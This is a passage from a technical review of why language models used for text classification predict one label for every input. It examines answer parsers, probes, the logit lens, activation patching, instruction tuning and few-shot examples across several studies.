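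The judge scores written answers while the other method uses probabilities, so the comparison changes two things at once and does not show that a judge is necessary. On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognised different ways of writing the same answer, and its scores were about as stable as the judge's. Careful rules can evidently replace a judge where the possible answers are easy to recognise, as they usually are in classification.

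Average accuracy can stay the same across prompts while individual answers change, for example if a rewording turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones. For each task, Hua and colleagues had people check one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 prompts. For 27 percent of the questions, some prompts led to a correct answer and others to a wrong one. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48 percent. Hua and colleagues see the overall result as evidence that prompts matter little. That is fair for comparing average scores, but less reassuring for a user who needs the right label for a particular text.

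None of the tasks in this study was text classification, so the results support the general argument about scoring more than they explain constant predictions. A judge can count "favourable" as "positive", but if the model writes "positive" about every review, the predictions will still be constant when a judge scores them. Guo and Yuan's two readings usually agreed, so poor scoring probably does not explain most of the constant predictions they found, although the lack of instructions still could.

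*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025), a study of multiple-choice questions, also blames the scoring. According to Pecher and colleagues, it argues that the usual ways of extracting an answer underestimate what models can do. Pecher and colleagues checked their own models' outputs by hand and concluded that this problem had only a limited effect on their results, but they acknowledge that their word search may have missed some correct answers.

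### How a parser can produce one label

When an evaluator uses text scoring, the result depends on the parser, the part of the program that extracts the label. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked five models to sort 200 news articles into "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Science/Technology". Their first parser found no label in 76 percent of the answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave when the prompt included five examples, and macro F1 was 0.256. With a new parser, failures fell to 2 percent and macro F1 rose to 0.785.

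The published code does not explain this striking difference. Dwivedi and Soni give an example of an answer that the first parser supposedly missed, a long sentence ending in "I would classify this as: World". But the first parser, as printed, searches the whole answer for each label, ignoring case, so it would find "World". The sentence also seems too long for the study's 20-token limit, which would have cut it off before the label.

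The only labels that the new parser can find and the printed version of the first would miss are different spellings of "Science/Technology". These cannot account for the improvement, because the new parser found labels in 148 more answers and only 51 of the 200 articles belonged to this class. If all 148 labels had been "Science/Technology", at least 97 would have been wrong, and macro F1 could not have reached 0.785. The parser that produced the low scores must have been stricter than the printed one, or something else changed between the two calculations. The reported scores show how much a parser might matter, but other researchers would not be able to reproduce the difference from the two printed programs.

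Both parsers also have a weakness that could create a constant prediction. The first checks the labels in a fixed order and returns the first one that appears anywhere in the answer. The second returns the label that appears earliest in the answer. The table shows what these rules return for invented answers, assuming the first parser checks "World" before the other labels. The last column shows the result of Pecher and colleagues' one-label rule, which counts a label only when it appears as a separate word.

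| Model's answer | First label in a fixed order | Earliest label in the text | Exactly one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Business | Business | Business |
| Business, because the firm sells worldwide | World | Business | Business |
| Sports, not World | World | Sports | No label |
| From World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology, I choose Sports | World | World | No label |

If a model repeated the list of labels before every answer, as in the last row, both of Dwivedi and Soni's parsers would return "World" for all 200 articles, even if the model chose the right topic each time. Accuracy would be 21.5 percent, the share of articles that are about world news, and macro F1 would be 0.088. The failure rate would be zero, so a reader could not tell from these figures that the parser was at fault. Primus-Merged's constant "A" arose in the same way.

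Accepting only answers with exactly one label would turn this constant prediction into 200 parse failures. The model would still get no credit for its correct answers, but the evaluator would see that there was a problem with the parsing. A parser that looked for the label after a fixed phrase, such as "Final answer:", could recover the correct answers if the model used the phrase reliably.

A strict answer format can cause failures of its own. Madhavan and colleagues required each answer to start with a label, followed by a colon and an explanation. They ran every text six times and recorded a failure if none of the six answers was valid. Without examples, 13 of the 900 texts failed. With two examples for each category, 476 failed, 337 of them because of parsing errors. Some answers contained a correct label, but the program rejected them because they began with "Classification:". The examples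 had apparently changed how the model wrote its answers.

### Full instructions do not remove prompt sensitivity

If vague prompts were the main cause of prompt sensitivity, different versions of a complete instruction should give similar results. The results on the exam questions fit this prediction, but others do not. When Pecher and colleagues scored the models' written answers on film reviews, the base LLaMA-3.1 averaged 72.7 percent with instruction prompts, with a standard deviation of 21.3 points. The base LLaMA-2's accuracy fell from 3.2 percent with minimal prompts to 0.2 percent with instruction prompts.

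These failures are not very surprising in base models, but the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.2 also varied widely, averaging 71.1 percent with a deviation of 19.5 points. Adding the tags that mark the user's part of the prompt raised the average to 87.3 percent and lowered the deviation to 3.7 points. Someone who blames the instructions could reasonably say that the prompt was incomplete without the tags, because instruction-tuned models learn from conversations that contain them. But this argument is impossible to test if "complete" means any prompt that works, so a fair test has to define a complete prompt before anyone sees the scores.

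Pecher and colleagues themselves conclude that the steadiest results need examples and an instruction-tuned model as well as instructions. They acknowledge that several studies with well-specified prompts also found large effects. *State of What Art?* by Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) is a large study of how paraphrasing the prompt changes accuracy, and *DOVE* by Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) found that changing the prompt can alter which model ranks first. Pecher and colleagues add that such studies often changed the prompt more than studies with minimal prompts did. A paraphrase may slightly alter the meaning of an instruction, which would justify some difference in the answers.

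Formatting changes are harder to dismiss in this way, because a different separator or an extra space does not change the meaning. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that such changes could affect accuracy enough to change the models' ranking. However, Pecher and colleagues list this study among those with underspecified prompts, so it cannot show how models respond to formatting when the instructions are complete. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* by Salinas and Morstatter (2024) is a better counterexample, because Pecher and colleagues count its prompts as well specified and cite it as evidence that small changes can have significant effects.

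A model can also give a constant prediction when its instructions are complete. Flan-T5-xl tended to answer "support" to every political post, even though its prompt named the task and listed the labels. Li and colleagues got much better results by changing only the label words.

Instructions might still have prevented many of the failures that Guo and Yuan found. To test this directly, researchers could add one sentence to the prompts that names the task and the two labels, and change nothing else. If "kind" and "cruel" then worked as well as "strong" and "weak", the missing instruction would be the better explanation. If the models still answered "kind" every time, the label words or the examples would remain the more likely cause.

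## Whether a model stuck on one label still tells the inputs apart

A model that labels every review "positive" may still distinguish favourable reviews from hostile ones without this changing its label, or it may not distinguish them at all. Accuracy alone cannot show which is true. In terms of the label log-odds, the dispute is over whether the evidence *e*(*x*) still varies between inputs when the label does not.

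If the model simply prefers one label word, it should still tell the inputs apart, giving hostile reviews lower log-odds for the positive label than favourable ones. Arbitrary labels such as "circle" and "square" are an exception, since the model may not have learned which shape stands for which class. If the examples cause the failure, Liu's account predicts that the model works out the right answer and then overwrites it with a label copied from the prompt. If vague instructions cause it, the model's middle layers should contain nearly as much information about the correct class under a vague prompt as under a clear one, and the failure should arise close to the output.

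All three views therefore allow for hidden knowledge, so finding some does not show which is right. Knowing where in the model the difference between inputs disappears helps more.

### Probes, the logit lens and patching

A language model passes its prompt through a stack of layers, 16 in Llama-3.2-1B and 32 in Llama-3-8B. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Attention heads in each layer bring in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

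A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the hidden states from one layer. The researcher runs the model on labelled reviews, records the hidden states, finds a weighted sum of their values that separates favourable from hostile reviews, and tests it on new reviews. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain information about the difference. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the model may not use this information.

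The logit lens needs no training. It takes the hidden state from a middle layer and applies the model's own final step to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Here *h*ₗ is the hidden state after layer *ℓ*, LayerNorm rescales it, and *W*ᵤ is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The lens decodes the hidden state as the model does at its final step, so *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that a correct answer from the lens is stronger evidence than a high probe score. The lens is only approximate, because middle layers normally pass their hidden states to later layers rather than to the final step.

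Activation patching tests whether specific internal values in a model affect its answer. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies those values from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes.

### Inputs that the log-odds still rank

The clearest evidence that a model stuck on one label still tells the inputs apart comes from its own output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared models of different sizes and reports one that answered "YES" every time and scored exactly 50 percent. At 0.6 billion parameters, accuracy in a forced choice between the two answers was 0.500, but a probe scored 0.964, and ranking the inputs by the margin between the answers scored 0.887. The model lost the distinction only at the last step, when it compared the margin with a badly placed threshold. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, option order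 and meaningful label words, accuracy fell as the threshold's misplacement grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A label bias added to intact evidence would produce this pattern.

Guo and Yuan found the same in most, but not all, of their stuck models. With eight examples in the prompt, probability scoring gave constant or nearly constant predictions in 45 conditions. In 36 of them, accuracy recovered when the threshold moved to the average log-odds, so the inputs must still have been in roughly the right order. In the other nine, the log-odds held no usable information about the input. These nine are the best evidence that a model stuck on one label sometimes doesn't tell the inputs apart, at least in its output. Its middle layers may still have distinguished them. Guo and Yuan trained no probes to check their claim that information about the input remains readable in stuck models.

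The difference between inputs can also be present in a model's log-odds but lost when the model generates its answer. With "true" and "false" as labels and examples in alternating order, LLaDA-Instruct wrote "true" for 69 to 99 percent of the inputs. Probability scoring, which uses a single pass through the same model, classified 65 to 94 percent of them correctly. LLaDA-Instruct is a diffusion model that fills in its answer over several steps, and those steps apparently erased the distinction.

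### Probes under good and poor prompts

Pecher and colleagues used probes to test whether vague prompts damage a model's internal processing. They trained a separate probe for each layer and prompt, using as many labelled texts as the test set contained. In the middle layers, probes did almost as well under minimal prompts as under instruction prompts, and only slightly worse than when the prompt included examples. The main exception was LLaMA-3.1 on exam questions, where instructions helped the probes noticeably. Probe accuracy peaked around layer 20 and then fell to about chance in the last layers. Pecher and colleagues conclude that the models can solve the task internally and that the damage from vague prompts occurs near the output.

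The result for the middle layers supports this, but the fall to chance in the last layers probably reflects a fault in the probes. The base LLaMA-3.1 classified 85.4 percent of film reviews correctly with instruction prompts. In a Llama model, a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state determines which of two label words is more probable. So if the probes used the hidden state at the same position, a probe with about 85 percent accuracy must exist, and training failed to find it. Probes for LLaMA-2 stayed near chance on exam questions, although the base model did clearly better than chance with instructions, so a probe's low accuracy evidently does little to show that a model lacks the answer.

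High probe accuracy can also mislead, because a probe trains on labelled data and may learn to solve the task on its own. Probes on film reviews already did well in the lower layers, where they may have relied on single words such as "dull". Halawi and colleagues consider high probe accuracy easy to achieve, especially on simple tasks and with high-dimensional hidden states.

Probing a model sometimes, but not always, reveals more than its answers do. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) compared probing and prompting on two tasks, using a ranking score where 1 is perfect. For passages with parallel phrasing, LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 0.93 when probed and 0.18 when prompted. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus reached about 0.9 from prompting alone, so the task can be done by prompting. For analogies between stories, the open models scored about 0.35 with either method. They seem to have had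 little hidden knowledge of these analogies, although the commercial models scored up to 0.82.

### Late layers that copy labels

Halawi and colleagues give the best evidence that late layers can make a model's answer worse. They tested 11 models on 14 classification datasets, using prompts whose example labels were either all correct or all consistently wrong, such as "business" for every sports story. Under the logit lens, accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt in the early layers, then diverged at a "critical layer" that was nearly the same for every dataset. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14. Removing every layer after the sixteenth raised GPT-J's average accuracy with wrong labels from 37.4 to 47.7 percent, and lowered it with correct labels only from 65.5 to 64.0 percent.

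They traced part of the damage to what they call false induction heads. These attention heads look for earlier examples of the same class as the new input and raise the probability of the labels that follow those examples. Removing five of them, about 1 percent of GPT-J's heads, narrowed the gap between correct and wrong labels by 38.9 percent on average, while removing five random heads had little effect.

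Halawi and colleagues compared each label's probability with its own median over the dataset, so a layer that always favoured one label gained nothing from doing so. But a model given consistently wrong labels still gives answers that depend on the input, so it is not making a constant prediction. The middle layers also held only part of the information needed to answer correctly. Without the late layers, GPT-J still did 16 points worse with wrong labels than with correct ones, compared with 28 points for the full model.

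Liu looked for the same pattern in models that were stuck on one label. Liu gave Llama-3.2-1B eight examples labelled "cat", followed by descriptions of dogs. The logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" for about 100 percent of the descriptions in layers 9 to 11, but for none by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

Because Liu again scored only descriptions of dogs, the middle layers may have favoured "dog" for every animal. Repeating the measurement with descriptions of cats would settle this. The late layers also lowered accuracy after balanced examples, from about 100 to 49 percent, so identical labels cannot be the only reason they lose the correct answer.

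In a patching experiment on Pythia-1B, Liu took each dog's run with balanced examples and copied the attention heads' output at the final token in layers 7, 10 and 11 into the run with eight "cat" examples. The average probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in the balanced run. Liu puts the recovery at 98.4 percent of the gap. Of the 560 possible sets of three layers, only one did better, and the average set recovered 18 percent. In Llama-3.2-1B, it took five layers to recover 89 percent.

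The experiment shows which layers carry the influence of the examples' labels, but not that the stuck run contained the right answer, because the copied values came from a run whose examples included the label "dog". Copying them from a balanced run on a description of a cat would help check this. If "dog" still became more probable, the copied values would encode that "dog" is a possible label, not which animal the text describes. Setting the heads that most favoured "cat" to zero did not restore "dog", in contrast to what Halawi and colleagues found. Both of Liu's models have only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently.

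A study of prompts that work makes Liu's account more plausible. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, examined three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, often using invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". They describe a process with three steps:

1. Heads in the middle layers write the class of each example's sentence into the hidden state at its label.
2. At the end of the prompt, the model computes the class of the new sentence.
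3. About ninety heads in the upper layers find the labels attached to that class and copy them.

When Gao and Gao replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class, the log-odds in favour of the right answer fell by 2.87. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class changed them by only 0.08. These models evidently compute a sentence's class separately from the label word. If this result extends from prompts with two labels to prompts with one, the copying heads would have only "cat" to copy after eight "cat" examples, even if the model had classified the new animal correctly.

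Gao and Gao also found about two dozen "brake" heads that lower the probability of whichever label came last. These heads might explain why Liu's models answered "cat" after alternating examples that ended in "dog", but the models could also have been continuing the alternating pattern.

### Where the lean towards one word appears

Guo and Yuan used the logit lens to find the layers where a model starts to favour one label word. In Llama-3 and iLLaDA, the log-odds stayed near zero through the middle layers and grew only in the last few. This result is consistent with all three views.

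For some label pairs, including "circle" and "square", LLaDA-Base, by contrast, strongly favored one label before the first layer. At that point, the hidden state at the answer slot is only the model's stored vector for a blank, which is the same in every prompt, so the preference must come from the label words and not from the review or the examples. An early preference does not determine the answer, however. LLaDA-Base also had one for "true" and "false", yet with eight alternating examples it still answered "true" a reasonable 41 percent of the time. For "positive" and "negative", the preference appeared only in late layers, but the model still got stuck on one label.

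### How far a rewording can move the output

Even if a model keeps the inputs apart under every prompt, a rewording can push them all to the same side of the threshold. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, estimate how large such a push could be (this is a different Liu). They treat the part of the model above a given layer as a smooth function that turns a hidden state *h* into the log probability of a token *y*. Suppose two prompts with the same meaning produce the hidden states *h*₀ and *h*₁. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its slope at one point, then gives

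$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top} (h_1 - h_0)$$

The size of this product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

$$\left|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\right| \lesssim \left\lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \right\rVert \cdot \left\lVert h_1 - h_0 \right\rVert$$

The gradient ∇ measures how quickly the output changes as the hidden state moves. If its length were 0.05 and the two hidden states were 70 apart, the log probabilities could differ by up to 3.5, a factor of about 33 in probability. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between reworded prompts grew from almost zero to about 70 across the layers, and this upper bound grew with it. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which mostly pulls images of the same class together, and conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because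 they push equivalent prompts apart.

This argument has three weaknesses. A high bound allows a large change in the output but does not guarantee one, since two hidden states can differ in ways that do not affect the answer. A linear approximation may also be inaccurate over a distance of 70. Finally, Liu and Chu rescaled the image classifier's vectors to equal length before measuring distances but apparently did not do this for the language models' hidden states, so some of the growth may come from hidden states getting longer in later layers.

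Liu and Chu also tested the idea by replacing one prompt's hidden state with the other's. In Qwen1.5-4B, replacing it a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the average difference in log probability from 2.49 to 1.66, and replacing it three quarters of the way through reduced the difference to 0.73. Some reduction is expected, because two runs that are identical at a late layer have few layers left in which to diverge.

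Their comparison of wording and content is more relevant to constant predictions. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets into 12 templates and calculated how much of the variation in the next token's score came from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more of the variation in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. If the same were true of the label log-odds, some templates could easily give every input the same label.

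But Liu and Chu analysed the score of a single token, not the difference between two answers' scores. At least four of their templates end right after the options, with no "Answer:" and no request to reply with a letter. These probably lower the scores of all the letters together, which increases the template's share of the variation without changing which letter scores highest. They also tested only models with at most 4 billion parameters.

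The distances between prompts qualify Pecher and colleagues' conclusion from their probes. They trained new probes for each prompt, so similar accuracy shows that the inputs remain separable under both kinds of prompt, but not that the hidden states are alike. A stricter test would train a probe under a good prompt and apply it unchanged under one that causes a constant prediction. If the probe still ranked the inputs correctly but gave them all the same label, the rewording would have shifted every hidden state along the direction that separates the classes.

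### Testing a particular model and prompt

An evaluator who has the label probabilities can test a stuck model without looking inside it, by computing the AUC of the label log-odds. An AUC well above 0.5 means the model still tells the inputs apart. With 100 favourable and 100 hostile reviews, log-odds unrelated to the reviews would usually give an AUC between 0.42 and 0.58, so a result of 0.7 would be clear evidence. With five of each, the range is about 0.12 to 0.88, so the same result could be chance.

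An AUC near 0.5 is harder to interpret. The tagged LLaMA-2 seemed unable to sort news articles at the scored position, yet it usually named the right topic later in its written answer. So the evaluator should first check that the model is about to give a label at that position. If it is, and the log-odds still do not separate the inputs, a probe on earlier layers can show whether the inputs were distinguishable there.

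Such a probe needs controls. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) accepts a probe's result only if the probe's answer reverses when the researcher changes the detail that determines the right answer, and random directions in the hidden state do no better than chance. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares its probes with text-only classifiers on inputs with misleading wording. For film reviews, an evaluator could use pairs such as "I expected a bad film and got a good one" and "I expected a good film and got a bad one". The two sentences contain the same words, so a probe that only counted words could not separate them. To test whether the model can also use the difference, the evaluator would have to shift the hidden state along the probe's direction and check whether the label changes.

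## Whether instruction tuning and added examples make classification steadier

An evaluator who gets constant predictions will probably first try using an instruction-tuned version of the model and adding a few examples to the prompt. Pecher and colleagues recommend both, but other studies found that one or the other made classification worse, in one case by 26 percentage points.

"Steadier" can mean that a model's score changes less when someone rewords the prompt, or that the model is less likely to give nearly every input the same label. The first does not imply the second, since a model that answers "positive" to every review under every wording has a score that never changes.

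### Base and tuned versions of the same model

The fairest way to measure the effect of instruction tuning is to give the same prompts to the base and tuned versions of one model, as Pecher and colleagues did with three Llama models. On exam questions, tuning raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 8 points with minimal prompts and 12 with instruction prompts. On news topics, it raised LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by 1 point with minimal prompts and 21 with instruction prompts. Both models gained more from tuning when the prompt stated the task.

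The tuned versions were not always steadier. With minimal prompts on the exam questions, the tuned LLaMA-3.1 varied more across the ten prompts than the base version. The tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B also varied more when Pecher and colleagues scored written answers to instruction prompts about film reviews, with a standard deviation nearly twice the base version's 10.4 points. The tuned version became both steadier and more accurate only when tags marked the user's part of the prompt.

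The tags can also create a problem under probability scoring. LLaMA-2 with tags probably predicted the same topic for every news article, although its written answers were mostly right. An evaluator who switches from a base model to a tuned one may therefore have to change both the prompt format and the scoring method.

Guo and Yuan tested one pair of base and instruction-tuned models, the diffusion models LLaDA-Base and LLaDA-Instruct, and tuning did not help. With eight alternating examples, both versions kept answering "circle", "positive", "kind" and "light". Tuning also seems to have added a failure, because with "true" and "false" as labels, LLaDA-Base used both words while LLaDA-Instruct mostly wrote "true". These prompts contained no instruction, so the tuned model had little chance to use what it had learned from tuning.

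*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) examined models whose label scores had collapsed although a probe could still separate the inputs. The collapse persisted across 20 variants of the prompt and label words. Base versions of Qwen3.5 showed the same gap between probe and score, so the gap does not depend on instruction tuning.

### Familiar and unfamiliar instructions

Instruction tuning can protect a model against rewording only if the model generalises from the instructions in its training data to new ones. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, using Flan-T5, Alpaca and T0++, which are now old models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters. (This is a different Sun from the one who studied typed decision models.) The researchers had 36 graduate students in language processing write 319 new instructions for the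 test tasks, then compared how the models performed with these and with instructions they had seen in training.

The new instructions were valid, yet they lowered the overall score of all five models. In Sun and colleagues' results, the losses range from 2.2 to 5.6 points and average 3.8, although they report an average of over five. Scores fell most on classification into several classes, where Alpaca-7B dropped from 32.1 to 16.4 percent and Alpaca-13B from 36.7 to 22.7 percent. T0++ lost 11.4 points on questions with two possible answers. On a large set of exam questions, no model lost more than 2.2 points, perhaps because the students' instructions for that format closely resembled the ones from training.

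The new instructions also made scores vary more from one wording to the next. For the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, the average standard deviation rose from 2.1 to 5.2 points. In a further test on seven datasets, the same model did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the right one. It had apparently learned to respond more to certain phrasings than to their meaning.

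Sun and colleagues found that tuning gave models incomplete protection, but they tested no base models, so their results don't show that tuning made models more sensitive. They also describe a study by Gu and colleagues in which a tuned T5 model handled altered instructions well when the prompt contained examples, but less well without them. If this holds more widely, examples can make up for some of what models don't learn from tuning.

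Newer tuned models look much steadier on a familiar task. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, three wordings of an instruction to classify sentiment. They used probability scoring and included no examples in the prompts. Across three collections of texts, the standard deviation between wordings never exceeded 1.8 points, even for the smallest model. However, only the opening line changed. Every prompt asked for one word, "positive" or "negative", and ended with "Answer:".

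Farajidizaji and Raina then asked the models to output the opposite of the true sentiment. The smallest model still gave the true sentiment for 83 to 95 percent of the texts, with almost no variation between wordings, so its steadiness came at least partly from ignoring the instruction. The 27-billion-parameter model mostly complied, giving the true sentiment for only 3 to 14 percent.

On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model gave the true sentiment 55.5 percent of the time on average across three wordings of the prompt. The standard deviation was 45 points, which implies a difference of at least 78 points between the best and worst wordings. The same model had varied by only 1.3 points on the ordinary task. Low variation on a task that a model has practised is therefore poor evidence that it will follow an unusual definition of the classes.

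### Tuned models under trivial restrictions

Instruction tuning may make some behaviour more fragile. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, asked models 40 open-ended questions and added small restrictions, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". A language model compared each restricted answer with an unrestricted one from the same model and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic. With the restrictions, ratings fell by 17 to 48 percent for seven tuned models. Among the three base models, ratings fell by 8 percent for Llama and 11 percent for Mistral, and rose by 7 percent for Qwen.

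The models could often write a full answer without the banned words. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues let Llama and Mistral answer freely and then rewrite the answer without those words, the rewrites kept over 90 percent of the original length, compared with about half when the models had to avoid the words from the start. The larger Llama-3.3-70B lost more than Llama-3.1-8B.

Although the tuned models lost more under the restrictions than the base models did, the tuned Llama and Mistral were still rated higher with restrictions (6.6 and 6.8 out of 10) than their base versions were without them (6.4 and 6.0). Only the tuned Qwen fell below its base version. These comparisons are rough because the judge never saw a base and a tuned answer side by side.

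The study has limited bearing on classification, because banning commas hardly affects a one-word answer, and covering less of a topic is not the same as always predicting one class. The closest parallel is MedGemma, which mostly predicted one tissue type when the prompt forbade both reasoning and a chosen answer. Both results suggest that a tuned model's ability can depend on being allowed to answer in its usual form. Giving MedGemma's prompts to an untuned version of the same model would show whether tuning is responsible there too.

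### From zero to eight examples

Dwivedi and Soni tested the usual expectation that examples help, and that more examples help more, using five models and 200 news articles. The instruction named the four topics and asked for only the category name, and the prompt contained between zero and eight examples. The table shows macro F1.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
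| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

The two commercial models, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly from examples, but 200 articles are too few to distinguish these gains from chance. Dwivedi and Soni estimate that it would take at least 700. Llama 3.1 8B needed one example to do well, but lost nearly all the improvement when given eight. The other two Llama models did best with no examples. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest of all the models with no examples but lowest with two.

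In none of these drops did the model give every article the same label. Sport, the most common topic, made up 29 percent of the articles, so a constant prediction would score at most 0.11. A model that used only two of the four labels could score at most 0.5, so even the score of 0.525 required at least three labels.

Llama 3.3 70B could still lean strongly towards one label. Suppose the four topics were equally common, and a model labelled every article correctly except for half of the sports, business and science articles, which it called "World". It would put 62.5 percent of its predictions on one label and have a macro F1 of 0.64. A model that got 64 percent of the articles right and spread its mistakes evenly would have the same score, so Llama's score of 0.635 fits either case.

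Dwivedi and Soni publish no predicted-label shares or confusion matrices. They report F1 for each topic, averaged over all six example counts, and for Llama 3.3 70B these scores lie between 0.72 and 0.78. The model could still favor one topic even though the scores are similar. In the invented case, F1 would be 0.57 for "World" and 0.67 for each of the other topics, and averaging over several prompts would make that difference even harder to see.

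The results are further evidence that a model can answer with labels it has not seen in the examples. A prompt with one example shows only one of the four labels, yet all five models scored between 0.69 and 0.90. Naming the categories in the instruction was evidently enough for the models to keep using the other labels. Missing labels might still explain part of the decline in Llama 3.3 70B, whose score recovered somewhat with five and eight examples, when the prompt could show all four topics. But this does not easily explain why it did better with one example than with two, or why Llama 3.1 8B failed with eight.

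Unreadable answers, which Dwivedi and Soni mention, are a plausible cause of Llama 3.1 8B's poor result with eight examples. If the model had classified as well as it did with two examples but given no readable label for 57 percent of the articles, it would have scored about 0.525, the result without examples. Dwivedi and Soni suggest instead that the eight examples overwhelmed the model's capacity, which is less likely because eight news items fill only a small part of the more than 100,000 tokens it can process.

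The order of the examples could also matter. Dwivedi and Soni always sorted them by topic, so a balanced prompt with eight examples ended with two that had the same label, which can cause recency bias. The study used only one set of examples for each prompt size. Its confidence intervals account for the choice of articles but not for the choice or order of examples, which can change accuracy by tens of points in some models. The large differences between columns may therefore have little to do with the number of examples. Repeating the test with ten random sets in random order would separate the effect of the number of examples from the effects of their choice and order.

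### Court decisions in Ukrainian

Adding examples can also make larger models less accurate. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (Ovcharov, 2026) compared prompts with no examples and with three examples on 273 court decisions. Seven models had to identify each case's type and outcome and extract the laws cited. Performance got worse with examples in 12 of the 21 combinations of model and task.

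Four of those 12 were changes of half a point or less in extracting laws, which is not classification. On the two classification tasks, 8 of 14 combinations got worse, 5 improved and 1 stayed the same. Examples never raised accuracy by more than 2.9 points, but they lowered it by 12.8 points for Nemotron Super 3 on case outcomes and by 26 points for Qwen 3 235B, from 93.8 to 67.8 percent. The much smaller Qwen 3 32B had the largest gain.

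The examples moved Qwen away from the most common label, and its fall in accuracy was not the result of a constant prediction either. The court had granted the request in 230 of the 273 cases, so always answering "granted" would have scored 84.2 percent. With examples, Qwen was wrong about 88 cases, and only 43 cases had another outcome. It must therefore have failed to answer "granted" in at least 45 cases where that was correct, up from 13 without examples.

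Ovcharov first suspected the choice of examples, because they favoured the rare outcomes. A second prompt used five examples in roughly natural proportions, four "granted" and one "denied". With this prompt, Qwen scored 67.4 percent, and Nemotron fell further, from 83.2 to 80.2 percent. This is good evidence against a simple majority-label bias, which would have pushed both models towards "granted" and brought their scores closer to 84.2 percent or above it.

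Ovcharov concludes that examples in Ukrainian interfere with the models because the language has so many word forms, but the experiments do not establish this. The second prompt also changed the number of examples and left out two outcomes. If its last example was the one labelled "denied", recency bias could have steered the models away from the majority outcome. Answers in a form the scoring program did not accept would also lower accuracy. Ovcharov reports results by outcome only for prompts without examples.

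In a test of different instructions, Qwen scored 60.1 percent with English instructions, up from 49.1 percent with the original Ukrainian prompt. Ovcharov takes this improvement as a sign that the prompt's language matters, but Qwen also scored 60.1 percent with a longer Ukrainian instruction that had numbered options. In the main results, Qwen scored 67.8 percent with the original prompt, and Ovcharov does not explain why this score was higher. Running the same prompts on translated court decisions would directly test the effect of language.

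### Turkish idioms and a moving threshold

Unlike the news and legal studies, *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) reports error counts that let a reader calculate how often each label was predicted. The task concerned Turkish verbs that sometimes lose their literal meaning, as "give" does in "to give inspiration" (to inspire) but not in "to give a pen." Three tuned models classified 147 sentences by whether they contained an idiomatic use, which 49 of them did.

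Karakaş and Şimşek used three prompts. The first had no examples, the second had one idiomatic and one literal example for each verb, and the third had a broader set of examples. The last column of the table shows the percentage of all sentences that the model labelled idiomatic. The true figure is 33 percent.

| Model | Examples | Idiomatic sentences found | Other sentences wrongly labelled idiomatic | Labelled idiomatic |
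|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0 of 49 | 3 of 98 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One per class and verb | 43 of 49 | 61 of 98 | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fuller prompt | 43 of 49 | 43 of 98 | 59% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 3 of 49 | 3 of 98 | 4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | One per class and verb | 41 of 49 | 18 of 98 | 40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Fuller prompt | 42 of 49 | 16 of 98 | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | None | 6 of 49 | 11 of 98 | 12% |
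| Qwen 2.5 14B | One per class and verb | 24 of 49 | 2 of 98 | 18% |
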